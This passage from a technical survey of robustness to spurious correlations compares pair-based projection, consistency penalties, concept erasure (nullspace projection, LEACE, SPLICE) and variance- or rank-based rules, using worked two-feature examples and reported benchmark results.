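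If r is smaller than r*, at least r* − r unstable directions remain after the projection. If a fixed classifier puts weight on any of them, its error rate can be arbitrarily close to 100% in some possible new domain with the same stable features and labels. A classifier that ignores the remaining directions avoids this failure, but the projection does not force it to ignore them.

Bai and colleagues tested these predictions on CueMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with two artificial colour cues. Each cue agrees with the label 95% of the time in training, and both cues oppose it in the target domain. The features have 96 dimensions, and the two unstable directions are known. With 256 pairs and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, raising g from 1/64 to 1 increased target accuracy from 3.4% to 75.9%. Removing the true unstable directions gave 80.3%. When the pairs never varied the second cue,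 accuracy was 0.02%, close to the total failure the theory allows.

The effect of the number of pairs also fits the theorem. Increasing k from 64 to 4,096 reduced the error in the estimated subspace from 0.129 to 0.016 and raised accuracy from 60.5% to 80.0%. Over the same range, the fourth term of the bound falls from 0.150 to 0.017 if C is set to 1 and the ln(1/η) term is left out. Because the theorem doesn't specify C, these results test only the predicted rate of decline. The experiment was also designed to have the kind of noise the theorem assumes, which real pairs may not have.

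### Penalising differences instead of removing them

A more common way to use pairs is a consistency penalty, which discourages the classifier from giving the two members of a pair different scores. For a linear score w·z, the penalty is

(λ/k) Σⱼ (w·δⱼ)² = λ Σₐ ℓₐ(uₐ·w)²,

where ℓₐ and uₐ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the pair covariance. The penalty acts on every direction in which the pairs differ, in proportion to the eigenvalue, whereas GRIT removes r directions completely and leaves the others alone. Pair covariances of diag(4, 1) and diag(9, 1) lead to the same GRIT projection when r = 1, but to different penalties.

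Noise in the pairs affects the two methods differently. On average it adds σ² to every eigenvalue, which doesn't change the eigenvectors, so GRIT's estimate keeps improving as pairs accumulate. The penalty, however, then acts on stable directions too. The bound that Bai and colleagues prove for it includes

λσ²‖w*‖²/2 + ρ²/(8λ(g + σ²)),

where ρ measures the size of the shift along U. A larger λ increases the first part, which is the damage to stable directions, and reduces the second, which is the remaining reliance on unstable ones. The best choice of λ makes the sum ρ‖w*‖σ/(2√(g + σ²)). This does not contain k, so more pairs would not reduce it.

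The CueMNIST results have the same pattern. The penalty gave 71.6% accuracy with 256 pairs and 71.4% with 4,096, while GRIT improved from 75.9% to 80.0%. The penalty did better than GRIT with only 64 pairs (63.8% against 60.5%) and with 256 much noisier pairs (39.1% against 35.9%). A soft penalty seems to be the safer choice when the subspace estimate is poor. The comparison at 4,096 pairs may be slightly unfair to the penalty, because the λ chosen by validation was the largest available in nine of ten runs, and a larger one might have done better.

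### Results on image features

Bai and colleagues then combined each method with eight training objectives on two datasets, using linear classifiers on frozen 512-dimensional CLIP features.

- In ColoredMNIST, the task is to tell whether a digit is at least five. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a classifier that uses only shape can be at most 75% accurate. Colour agrees with the label in 90% and 80% of images in the two training domains, but only 10% in the test domain. The 256 pairs show the same digit in both colours.
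- In Waterbirds, the 240 pairs show the same bird on land and on water. All methods train on the same images, including both members of each pair, but only the pair-based methods know which images belong together.

The table gives test accuracy for ColoredMNIST and worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, averaged over ten runs.

| Training objective | ColoredMNIST: alone | with penalty | with GRIT | Waterbirds: alone | with penalty | with GRIT |
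|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.0% | 57.2% | 67.9% | 52.7% | 66.8% | 70.1% |
| Spectral decoupling (penalises large scores) | 17.0% | 56.7% | 67.8% | 52.1% | 66.8% | 70.1% |
| Risk distribution matching (aligns the domains' losses) | 40.0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 52.8% | 78.6% | 76.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 59.9% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 47.8% | 77.9% | 78.8% |
| V-REx (equalises the domains' average losses) | 54.8% | 60.0% | 68.2% | 48.3% | 78.1% | 81.0% |
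| Fishr (matches the variance of gradients) | 65.3% | 65.3% | 68.9% | 47.2% | 76.7% | 80.8% |
| GroupDRO | 30.9% | 61.5% | 68.0% | 79.8% | 81.7% | 81.9% |
| LISA (trains on mixtures of examples) | 36.7% | 61.6% | 67.8% | 79.7% | 80.8% | 82.3% |

GRIT improved all 16 results and beat the penalty in 15 of them. With GroupDRO on Waterbirds, its lead over the penalty was only 0.25 points, with a 95% interval from −0.44 to 0.95. GroupDRO without pairs scored 79.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 70.1% for ERM with GRIT. GroupDRO needs a background label for every training image, so the two methods suit developers with different information. All the Waterbirds results also relied on background labels in the validation data.

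The task in UrbanCars is to classify cars as urban or country models. The training images contain two shortcuts, the background and a second object, which each agree with the label 95% of the time. Bai and colleagues used 256 pairs throughout and varied what differed within each pair. In the table, "background shift" means accuracy when the background conflicts with the label and the object agrees with it, and "object shift" means the reverse.

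| Method | Pairs | Background shift | Object shift | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 45.4% | 76.0% | 20.4% |
| GRIT | 256 background | 88.5% | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| GRIT | 128 of each | 79.1% | 85.1% | 71.9% |
| GRIT | 256 object | 53.9% | 94.1% | 43.8% |
| Penalty | 256 background | 85.7% | 65.1% | 52.9% |
| Penalty | 128 of each | 76.0% | 84.4% | 68.3% |
| Penalty | 256 object | 54.7% | 80.2% | 42.6% |

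With background pairs alone, GRIT nearly doubled accuracy under background shift but did worse than ERM under object shift. Without the background shortcut, the classifier apparently relied more on the object shortcut. ERM's 76.0% accuracy under object shift is noisy, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points across runs, but the decline is probably real because ERM with GRIT's optimiser settings scored 82.5% under the same shift, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Mixing background and object pairs gave the best worst-group accuracy.

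The benefit of mixing depended heavily on how Bai and colleagues chose the hyperparameters. The figures above use the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they instead weighted the validation groups by their frequency in training, worst-group accuracy was 51.7% with mixed pairs, 49.3% with background pairs and 15.3% with ERM. GRIT still helped a lot, but a developer who doesn't know which groups to check would benefit much less from it.

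The experiment also suggests that a nuisance may not correspond to a single direction. Explaining 90% of the squared size of the differences took 151 of the 512 dimensions for the background and 166 for the object. The leading directions of the two sets overlapped strongly. A projection of modest rank can therefore remove only the main part of such a nuisance, and some of what it removes may belong to something else.

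### Projecting out texture

An older method requires only a guess about what kind of information is superficial, without pairs or domain labels. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, guessed that it was texture. Their method, HEX, adds a second branch to an image classifier. The branch's only input is a version of the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, a table of how often pixels of one brightness lie next to pixels of another. The table describes texture well but shape badly.

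For a mini-batch of images, let F_A be the matrix of class scores computed from both branches and F_G the matrix computed from the texture branch alone. HEX trains the network on

F_L = (I − F_G(F_GᵀF_G)⁻¹F_Gᵀ)F_A.

Each row of these matrices is one image, so the projection acts across the images in the batch, not across the directions of feature space. The result is the residual from a linear regression of the scores on the texture scores. At test time, the network replaces the texture branch's output with zeros. HEX therefore encourages the network to ignore texture, but doesn't guarantee exact invariance to any direction.

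On the PACS benchmark, HEX raised the average accuracy of AlexNet, an early image network, from 67.0% to 70.2%. Accuracy rose by 6.6 points on cartoons and 0.2 on photographs. The best competing method reached 70.3%, but it used domain labels and a model about three times as large.

HEX had mixed results in a small test on the Office dataset, which has pictures of objects from Amazon, a webcam and a DSLR camera. It improved accuracy on the Amazon pictures from 11.2% to 14.7%, but lowered it from 40.5% to 34.3% on the DSLR pictures and from 40.0% to 37.8% on the webcam pictures. Wang and colleagues point out that the webcam and DSLR pictures have similar backgrounds. When one was the test domain and the other was in training, the background was a useful clue, and discarding it lowered accuracy.

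The guess about texture can also be partly wrong. In the HEX paper, a simple classifier could identify 14% to 16% of digits from the features of a texture branch trained to recognise them, where chance is 10%. HEX projects that information out as well, and the paper reports a slight loss of accuracy on ordinary MNIST.

### Removing what a probe detects

If each training example has a label for the nuisance attribute, a natural approach is to train a linear probe to predict the attribute and remove the direction that the probe uses. One round is often not enough, because a new probe can find another direction that also predicts the attribute. Iterative nullspace projection, introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), therefore repeats the procedure:

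1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the current features.
2. Project the features onto the null space of its weights, which for a two-valued attribute removes one direction.
3. Repeat until a linear classifier can no longer predict the attribute.

The first step is weak because a probe uses whatever predicts the attribute. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that this step can fail even under very favourable conditions. They assumed that some coordinates of the feature space contain only the attribute and the others contain only the task. They also assumed that the attribute coordinates alone can predict the attribute perfectly, so the task coordinates are unnecessary for predicting it.

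A probe trained to predict the attribute may use task features even when the attribute coordinates are enough. Take the probe with the largest margin among those that use only the attribute coordinates, where the margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest examples. If the task features happen to separate the two attribute values among those nearest examples, giving the task features a small weight moves all of them further from the boundary. The other examples were already further away, so the overall margin increases if the weight is small enough. Training for the largest margin therefore produces a tilted probe, with some weight on task features. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if it runs long enough.

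Projecting out a tilted direction mixes the attribute into the task coordinates, and later projections cannot undo this. Each round that finds a new direction removes some of the remaining information, so enough rounds can destroy all the information in the features.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that did not use the attribute, because they had trained them only on examples with the same value of it. A sound removal method should leave such a classifier's predictions unchanged. On MultiNLI, where the attribute was the presence of negation words, nullspace projection reduced the classifier to random guessing at every correlation between attribute and label they tried, except zero. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%.

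Stopping early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task where label and attribute agreed in 80% of examples, the original classifier ignored the attribute. By the round in which task accuracy first dropped, changing the attribute in the text shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. They also tested adversarial training, in which the network learns features that a probe cannot use to predict the attribute. This reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation words in MultiNLI, and made no significant difference on the Twitter data. As an alternative, they suggested training on pairs that differ only in the attribute. This should preserve the task features if the pairs are good, but its effectiveness is limited by how well the pairs cover the attribute.

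### Erasing an attribute in one step

Later methods do not use a probe. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes removing a single direction, the difference between the mean features of the two attribute groups. On word embeddings with gender as the attribute, this prevented linear classifiers from predicting gender about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection did, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

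One direction is enough because of a result that *LEACE* (2023) builds on. No linear classifier can predict an attribute c better than a constant guess if and only if every feature has zero covariance with c. For an attribute with values 0 and 1, where a share π of examples have the value 1,

Cov(x, c) = π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the group means. The covariance is zero exactly when the means are equal, so removing the difference between them achieves this. "Better" here refers to the average of a convex loss such as logistic loss. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, a linear score can still rank examples from the two groups better than chance when their means are equal.

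Many linear maps satisfy the zero-covariance condition. LEACE chooses the one that changes the features least on average, in three steps:

1. Whiten the features, rescaling them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
2. Project out the direction of their covariance with c.
3. Undo the whitening.

The result is usually an *oblique* projection, which sets the features' component along one direction to zero but also shifts the features along others. If c has more than two values, the eraser may have to remove several directions. Once fitted with attribute labels, the eraser can be applied to unlabelled examples.

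Nonlinear classifiers can often still recover the attribute after linear erasure. To prevent this, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learn an orthogonal projection that makes the whole distribution of the features match across attribute values, not just the mean. They compare the distributions with a Gaussian kernel, much as domain-invariant component analysis compares domains. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the attribute but also more of the other information.

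### When the attribute correlates with the label

Zero covariance with the attribute is the wrong goal if the attribute and the label are correlated in the training data. A classifier that doesn't use the attribute but predicts the label well will still have scores that correlate with the attribute, because the label does, so requiring zero covariance rules it out. The first section described the same problem for methods that require equal p(z) across domains, which here correspond to attribute values.

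A variant of the two-feature example shows the damage. Let the label y and the attribute c each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let them agree in 90% of training examples. Let z₁ = y + noise and z₂ = c + noise, with independent noise of variance 1. The covariance of the features with c is (0.8, 1), because y has a covariance of 0.8 with c. Erasure removes this direction, which lies partly along the stable feature z₁. A linear classifier can then use only the score z₁ − 0.8z₂.

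| Linear classifier | Accuracy when c agrees with y | Accuracy when c disagrees with y |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares, z₁ + 0.59z₂ | 91% | 64% |
| After erasing c, z₁ − 0.8z₂ | 56% | 92% |
| Stable feature only, z₁ | 84% | 84% |

Erasure lowers worst-group accuracy from 64% to 56%, and the worst group is now the one where the attribute and label agree. The classifier still depends on the attribute, but with the opposite sign.

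Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a method called SPLICE for correlated attributes. It adds a second condition to LEACE, so that the projection P must satisfy

P Cov(x, c) = 0 and P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y).

Among the maps that meet both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that changes the features least. The second condition preserves the covariance with the label, but it cannot recover information that the first removes. Holstege and colleagues prove that any two projections that set the same directions to zero lead to the same predictions if one refits a linear classifier without regularisation, so SPLICE and LEACE would perform identically in that case.

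In the example, the second condition changes only the scale of the score. A fixed classifier whose score is z₁ has a score of 0.68(z₁ − 0.8z₂) after LEACE and 2.78(z₁ − 0.8z₂) after SPLICE. SPLICE restores the average difference in score between the two classes to its original size, but it increases the noise by the same factor, so accuracy is the same as after LEACE. With many features, the scale of one direction relative to the others matters if the final layer is left as it was, or if it is refitted with weight decay, which favours directions along which the features vary more.

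Holstege and colleagues erased gender and then refitted a classifier with regularisation to recognise professors from short biographies. They did the same for detecting toxic comments, erasing the language of the comment. As the correlation between attribute and label grew, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE in both average and worst-group accuracy on test data without that correlation.

They also applied the projections to the last layer of Llama language models without refitting anything, aiming to remove gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59 before SPLICE and by 0.79 after it. For the factual score, the multiplier was 15.7 originally, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE. The corresponding figures for Llama 3 8B were 19.0,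 7.7 and 13.4. So SPLICE kept more factual information than LEACE, but it changed how strongly the model used that information. Holstege and colleagues say that SPLICE sometimes fails on middle layers.

Another option is to impose the zero-covariance condition separately within each class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, which refers to SPLICE as SPLINCE, contrasts this task-conditional condition with the global one. In the example, z₁ has no covariance with c within each class, so conditional erasure removes only z₂ and leaves a classifier with 84% accuracy in both groups. Conditional erasure would damage a stable feature whose distribution within a class differed between attribute values, as methods that match p(z|y) across domains would.

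### Document embeddings and CLIP features

Erasure works well when the attribute has little to do with the content. Search and clustering tools compare texts using vectors called document embeddings. Texts from the same source or in the same language tend to have similar embeddings, whatever they are about. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) used LEACE to erase the source or language from the embeddings of ten models.

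The largest gains were on summaries of Swiss court cases, where the task was to find the summary of the same case in another language. With the multilingual model E5-large, the matching summary ranked first in searches for 82.6% of German and Italian summaries, up from 17.5%. Clustering political texts by topic also improved, although some gains were negligible. Erasers fitted to one collection did not reduce performance on unrelated search and similarity benchmarks.

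The court data are close to ideal for LEACE because the same cases appear in every language, so language is almost unrelated to content. Erasing the source did not help with English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which contributed only a few articles. Fan and colleagues also mention earlier work on multilingual search in which LEACE gave mixed results. These experiments test whether known sources become comparable, which is easier than predicting in an unseen domain.

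For CLIP, which represents images and text in a shared space, written descriptions can replace attribute labels. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) decomposed image embeddings into 50 directions, rotated to make each one easier to interpret. It used text descriptions to identify the directions related to backgrounds, and rebuilt the embeddings without them. It then classified images by comparing the rebuilt embeddings with the class names, without training a classifier.

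On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.1% to 60.7% and average accuracy from 84.8% to 89.6%. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 directions gave only 39.0% in the worst group, so nearly all of the gain came from removing the background. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 74.2% to 75.1%. Choosing directions by description avoids fitting a probe to data in which birds and backgrounds are correlated, but someone still has to know that the background is the problem.

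Newer work looks for such concepts inside the network instead of in its final embeddings. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traces how concepts in one layer of CLIP feed into concepts in later layers, and removes the spurious ones that a linear probe relies on. Removing them raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 23%, compared with 5% for sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting activations into interpretable parts. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) deletes background-related components of CLIP's weight matrices, and also reports better overall and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

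## Are low-variance directions the spurious ones?

The methods described so far need information about the nuisance, such as domain labels, matched pairs or at least a guess about what is superficial. A rule that identified spurious directions from the features alone would avoid this requirement. One such rule is to discard weak directions, along which the training features barely vary. This could work if a few strong directions carry what the task needs, while details peculiar to each domain are spread thinly over the rest. Networks that look for common principal components across domains rely on a related assumption when they favour high-variance axes.

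### Penalising the rank of the features

Shi, Ming and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization via Nuclear Norm Regularization*, built this idea into training. Let Φ(X) be the matrix of features for a batch of images, with one row per image. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure how far the features extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. Gradient descent cannot reduce a whole-number count smoothly, so Shi and colleagues penalise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. They fine-tune a pretrained network Φ and a linear head a to minimise

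L(a, Φ) + λ‖Φ(X)‖₊, where ‖Φ(X)‖₊ = σ₁ + σ₂ + …

and L is the usual classification loss. The method needs no domain labels and adds two lines of code.

The nuclear norm adds up the singular values without squaring them. An earlier method for transfer between domains, from *Feature Transformation Ensemble Model with Batch Spectral Regularization for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* (2020), penalised the sum of their squares instead. That equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix, so it shrinks the features without favouring a low rank. For example, singular values of (1, 1) and (1.41, 0) have the same sum of squares, but their nuclear norms are 2 and 1.41. The nuclear norm also grows at the same rate with a singular value however small the value is, so a weak direction shrinks all the way to zero unless it reduces the classification loss by enough to offset the penalty.

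Whether this removes the right directions depends on Shi and colleagues' explicit assumption that spurious features correlate less with the label than invariant ones do. If that holds, the classification loss preserves the invariant features and the penalty removes the spurious ones.

Their toy task satisfies the assumption. The invariant feature always has the same sign as the label, while the spurious one matches the label's sign 70% of the time in training and 30% in the new domain. ERM reached 76% accuracy in the new domain, and the penalty raised this to 94%. A classifier that used only the invariant feature would have scored 100%.

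### What the rank theorem assumes

Shi and colleagues also prove that limiting the rank can turn a complete failure into a complete success. Their model has r invariant features and d − r spurious ones. Each invariant feature times the label is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the feature's sign alone determines the label. Each spurious feature times the label has a mean of γ in training and −γ in the new domain, where γ is less than ½. The network can only multiply each feature by its own weight and sum the results, so its rank is the number of features with non-zero weight.

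With weight decay, ERM uses every feature. It gives each invariant feature a weight α and each spurious feature a smaller weight β, which is still more than 4γα/3. The average score of a positive example in the new domain is then

rα/2 − (d − r)βγ.

The theorem assumes d − r > r/γ², so the second term is more than 4rα/3 and outweighs the first. Accuracy in the new domain is at most e^(−r/10), which is below 3% for every r the conditions allow. If the network is limited to at most r features, however, it uses only invariant ones and its predictions are always correct.

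These conditions favour the method. The theorem requires more than four spurious features for each invariant one, every spurious feature to be a weaker predictor than every invariant one, and a rank limit no greater than r, which nobody knows for a real network. It also applies to a hard limit on the rank, for which the nuclear norm is only a substitute.

The first section's two-feature example violates the main assumption. In its pooled training data, the label has a correlation of 0.71 with the stable feature z₁ and 0.80 with the spurious feature z₂. A network limited to one feature would use z₂, and its accuracy in the new domain would be 16%.

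A more flexible network can avoid the choice. If Φ can be any linear map, it can compute ERM's score z₁ + 1.2z₂ and output only that number, so the features already have rank one. The nuclear norm then measures only the overall size of the score. With a squared loss, the best score of any given size points in the same direction as ERM's, so the penalty changes neither the ratio of the weights nor the 45% accuracy in the new domain. Other losses can behave differently, as the toy task shows, but a low rank does not by itself prevent a network from mixing stable and spurious features.

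### Results with the nuclear norm

On five standard image benchmarks, the penalty improved both ERM and SWAD, a method that averages a network's weights over training. The table gives accuracy on the domain left out of training.

| Benchmark | ERM | ERM with penalty | SWAD | SWAD with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5% | 78.3% | 79.1% | 79.8% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 85.6% | 88.1% | 88.5% |
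| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 68.1% | 70.6% | 71.3% |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1% | 49.6% | 50.0% | 52.2% |
| DomainNet (six styles, 345 classes) | 40.9% | 43.4% | 46.5% | 47.1% |
| Average | 63.3% | 65.0% | 66.9% | 67.8% |

The penalty consistently raises average accuracy, which many methods do not. But Shi and colleagues took the figures for plain ERM and SWAD from earlier papers, so differences in the training runs may account for part of the gain. The averages also include some drops in accuracy on individual domains. On PACS, the penalty raised ERM's accuracy by 2.7 points on art paintings but lowered it slightly on cartoons, photographs and sketches.

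As the penalty weight λ increased, accuracy in the new domain first rose and then fell. Shi and colleagues attribute the rise to the loss of spurious features and the fall to the loss of invariant ones. This explanation fits the curve, but they did not identify which features disappeared at each stage. They also tracked the stable rank, Σσᵢ²/σ₁², which estimates the number of directions in substantial use. Even without the penalty, it was only about 50 on VLCS, out of 2,048 dimensions, and a little over 100 on DomainNet. Ordinary training had therefore already concentrated the features in relatively few directions.

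### Minimising the spread within each class

A different argument leads to a rule that sounds similar. Some features that pass the test of invariant risk minimisation in the training domains may still change in a new one. If every training photograph of a cow shows grass, grass will look invariant. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*, tried to filter out such features by adding a term to the objective:

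L_IRM + βH(Z | Y).

The conditional entropy H(Z | Y) measures how unpredictable the features Z remain once the class label Y is known. The assumption is that invariant features are more predictable within a class than spurious ones. For example, the argument would be that cows all have roughly the same shape but appear against many different backgrounds.

The proof considers a feature Z = aZ_inv + bZ_sp that mixes an invariant part with a spurious part. The two parts are independent given the label, and Nguyen and colleagues set the within-class variances of Z_inv, Z_sp and Z all to 1, so a² + b² = 1. A standard inequality then gives

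H(Z | Y) ≥ a²H(Z_inv | Y) + b²H(Z_sp | Y).

Z_inv has the lower entropy, so the right-hand side is smallest when b = 0. A tight enough limit on H(Z | Y) therefore forces the network to drop the spurious part.

With both within-class variances set to 1, the two features' entropies can differ only because their distributions have different shapes. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so the theorem requires the invariant feature to be, roughly, less Gaussian than the spurious one. This requirement has little to do with the intuition about cows. In the two-feature example, z₁ is Gaussian within a class, while the pooled z₂ is a mixture of two Gaussians. After normalisation, z₂ therefore has slightly lower entropy than z₁, and the assumption fails. Without normalisation, z₂ has higher entropy, and the assumption holds.

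In experiments, the method did very well on one dataset of coloured handwritten digits and failed on a similar one. In CS-CMNIST, the task is to recognise all ten digits, and colour is correlated with the digit in training but unrelated to it in the test domain. Adding the entropy term to invariant risk minimisation raised accuracy from 61.5% to 85.7%, compared with 60.3% for ERM. AC-CMNIST has the same design as the previous section's ColoredMNIST. There the method's accuracy was 17.5%, against 17.2% for ERM and 50% for random guessing.

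Nguyen and colleagues attribute the second result to strong spurious correlations, but the design of the dataset suggests a more specific reason. In training, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time on average. Given the label, the entropy of shape is therefore about 0.81 bits and that of colour about 0.61 bits. The entropy term favours colour, the spurious feature, because it is more predictable within a class. Colour is also more correlated with the label, so this dataset violates the assumption behind the nuclear norm too.

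On a set of synthetic linear problems with six domains, the method scored 84% and 90%, against 86% for invariant risk minimisation on both. The standard deviations were between 17 and 19 points, so these differences are little evidence that either method is better. With three domains, every method was close to chance.

### The two rules concern different variances

A feature's variance is the sum of its variance within classes and the variance between class averages. Discarding weak directions removes features with little total variance. The conditional-entropy rule, in its intuitive form, removes features with high variance within classes. A feature with little total variance usually also varies little within classes, so the first rule tends to discard features that the second would keep.

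The two-feature example makes the conflict explicit. The last column shows the spurious feature in different units, multiplied by 0.3.

| Pooled training data | z₁ (stable) | z₂ (spurious) | 0.3z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance between classes | 1 | 2.25 | 0.20 |
| Variance within classes | 1 | 1.25 | 0.11 |
| Total variance | 2 | 3.5 | 0.32 |
| Correlation with the label | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the original units, the first rule keeps the spurious feature and the second keeps the stable one. The rescaling reverses this. Selecting features by their correlation with the label gives the same result in any units, but here it keeps the spurious feature.

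### Principal components and the choice of units

The simplest way to discard low-variance directions in frozen features is to keep only the leading principal components. In the two-feature example, the pooled covariance matrix is [[2, 1.5], [1.5, 3.5]], with eigenvalues of 4.43 and 1.07. The eigenvector for the larger eigenvalue is proportional to (1, 1.62), so a classifier restricted to the top component must use the score z₁ + 1.62z₂. This classifier relies on the spurious feature more than ERM does, and its accuracy in the new domain is 37%, below ERM's 45%.

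Multiplying z₂ by 0.3 before computing the components changes the covariance matrix to [[2, 0.45], [0.45, 0.315]], and the top component now points almost entirely along z₁.

| Features given to principal component analysis | Score, in the original units | First training domain | Second training domain | New domain, a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ and z₂ | z₁ + 1.62z₂ | 92% | 99% | 37% |
| z₁ and 0.3z₂ | z₁ + 0.08z₂ | 86% | 87% | 82% |
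| 0.3z₁ and z₂ | z₁ + 25z₂ | 85% | 98% | 17% |
| Both scaled to variance 1 | z₁ + 0.76z₂ | 92% | 98% | 58% |

The features contain the same information in all four rows, and that information changes between domains in the same way. Ordinary least squares would give 45% in the new domain for every row, because it adjusts the weights to undo any rescaling. The rows differ only in the features' units, which don't indicate whether a feature is stable. Scaling both features to the same variance doesn't identify the spurious one either, because two positively correlated features of equal variance always have (1, 1) as their top component, whichever of them is spurious.

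Weight decay applies a softer version of the same rule. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on the squared weights, multiplies the fitted weight along a component with variance ℓ by ℓ/(ℓ + λ), so the weights on low-variance components shrink most. In the example, raising λ moves the ratio of the weights from 1:1.2 towards 1:1.5, and accuracy in the new domain falls from 45% to 39%. If z₂ were multiplied by 0.3, raising λ would instead increase accuracy towards 80%.

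Bombari and Mondelli analyse this effect in general in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025). They split each input into a core part, which determines the label up to noise, and a spurious part correlated with it. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they replace the core part with one from an unrelated example, for instance by putting a truck in front of a boat's blue background, and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. With enough data and no penalty, the expected reliance is zero. Adding a penalty makes it nonzero, and their upper bound on it grows with the largest eigenvalue of the spurious part's covariance.

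They then tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks. Partly whitening the backgrounds, which spread their variance more evenly across directions, made the model rely on them less but increased the error on ordinary test images, where the background is a useful clue. This is a problem for anyone who tunes the penalty on in-domain data because, under the theorem's conditions, the λ with the lowest in-domain error lies in a range where reliance on the spurious part is positive and still increasing with λ.

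In those images, the harmful directions were the high-variance ones. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) hypothesises something similar for methods that flag unfamiliar inputs. Changes in an unfamiliar object's colour may lie along high-variance feature directions, which many of these methods give less weight, so they can miss objects that look very different from the training data.

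### Low rank as a symptom of a shortcut

Park, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization*, found direct evidence against the idea that compressing the features removes shortcuts. They trained networks on coloured digits and varied how often colour agreed with the label. The effective rank of the features, which measures how evenly their singular values are spread, was lower when the shortcut was stronger. A network that can rely on colour doesn't have to represent shape in as much detail.

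They then deliberately lowered the rank by adding a term that rewards correlations between features. In one test, each image had two background colours, one matching the label in 99% of the training images and the other in 95%.

| Test images | ERM | With rank pushed down |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 95% colour conflicts with the label | 96.6% | 41.6% |
| Only the 99% colour conflicts | 29.3% | 8.7% |
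| Both conflict | 7.6% | 6.1% |

Park and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct single-colour images from such features. The reconstructions kept the colour but blurred the digit, and sometimes replaced it with the digit that usually had that colour. This happened because the compression had discarded the invariant feature, the digit's shape.

This made the network trained with the rank term useful for detecting images that went against the shortcut. On coloured digits, it misclassified 96% of such training images, compared with 20% for ERM. Park and colleagues then gave the misclassified images more weight when training a second network. Their rank term differs from the nuclear norm and they applied it strongly, so the result does not contradict the gains of Shi and colleagues. It does show that penalising rank can make a network rely on the shortcut when the shortcut is both simpler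 than the invariant feature and a better predictor in training.

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained skin-disease classifiers partly on synthetic images. It took 5.4% fewer principal components to account for 90% of the variance in these classifiers' features than in those of classifiers trained with conventional image alterations. Ktena and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had suppressed domain-specific information, but it could equally mean that a network had come to rely on a shortcut. They had better evidence that the synthetic images helped, including higher accuracy in new domains.

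### One training set, two opposite answers

In *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?*, Yoshida and Nitanda (2025) used the optimiser to control whether training favours high- or low-variance directions. They preconditioned the first layer by multiplying its gradient by Σᵖ before each training step, where Σ is the covariance of the inputs and p is an adjustable exponent. An input component with variance v then influences training in proportion to v^(p+1). If two components have variances of 100 and 1, ordinary gradient descent (p = 0) weights them 100 to 1, p = −1 weights them equally, and p = −2 weights them 1 to 100.

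For a network with a single neuron and Gaussian inputs, a larger p provably makes the neuron more sensitive to high-variance components. Every p reaches the same final loss, so we cannot tell from the loss which components the neuron depends on.

Their main experiment used handwritten digits with a faint noise pattern added, a different one for each digit class. Either the digit or the noise is enough to predict the label. The digit lies mostly in high-variance directions, while the noise matters most in low-variance ones. They compared seven optimisers, each of which corresponds roughly to some value of p, and tested the networks in two ways:

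- When the noise no longer matched the label but the digit did, the best optimiser was sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours strong directions. Gradient descent came next, and second-order methods, which level out the variances, did worst.
- When the digit no longer matched the label but the noise did, the order was reversed.

Accuracy on in-domain validation data was close to 100% throughout. Varying p within a single optimiser produced the same reversal.

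Both tests use the same training data and differ only in which feature later breaks, so no rule based on the variances in that data could give the right answer both times. Information from a second domain, where one of the two features had already started to fail, could have shown which one was unreliable.

### Weak components that predict the label

Low-variance directions can hold much of what a classifier needs, even when the domain doesn't change. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) computed the 3,072 principal components of the pixels in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and trained networks on images rebuilt from only some of these components.

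| Components kept | Share of the variance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | about 72% | about 43% |
| All but the first 512 | about 2% | about 85% |
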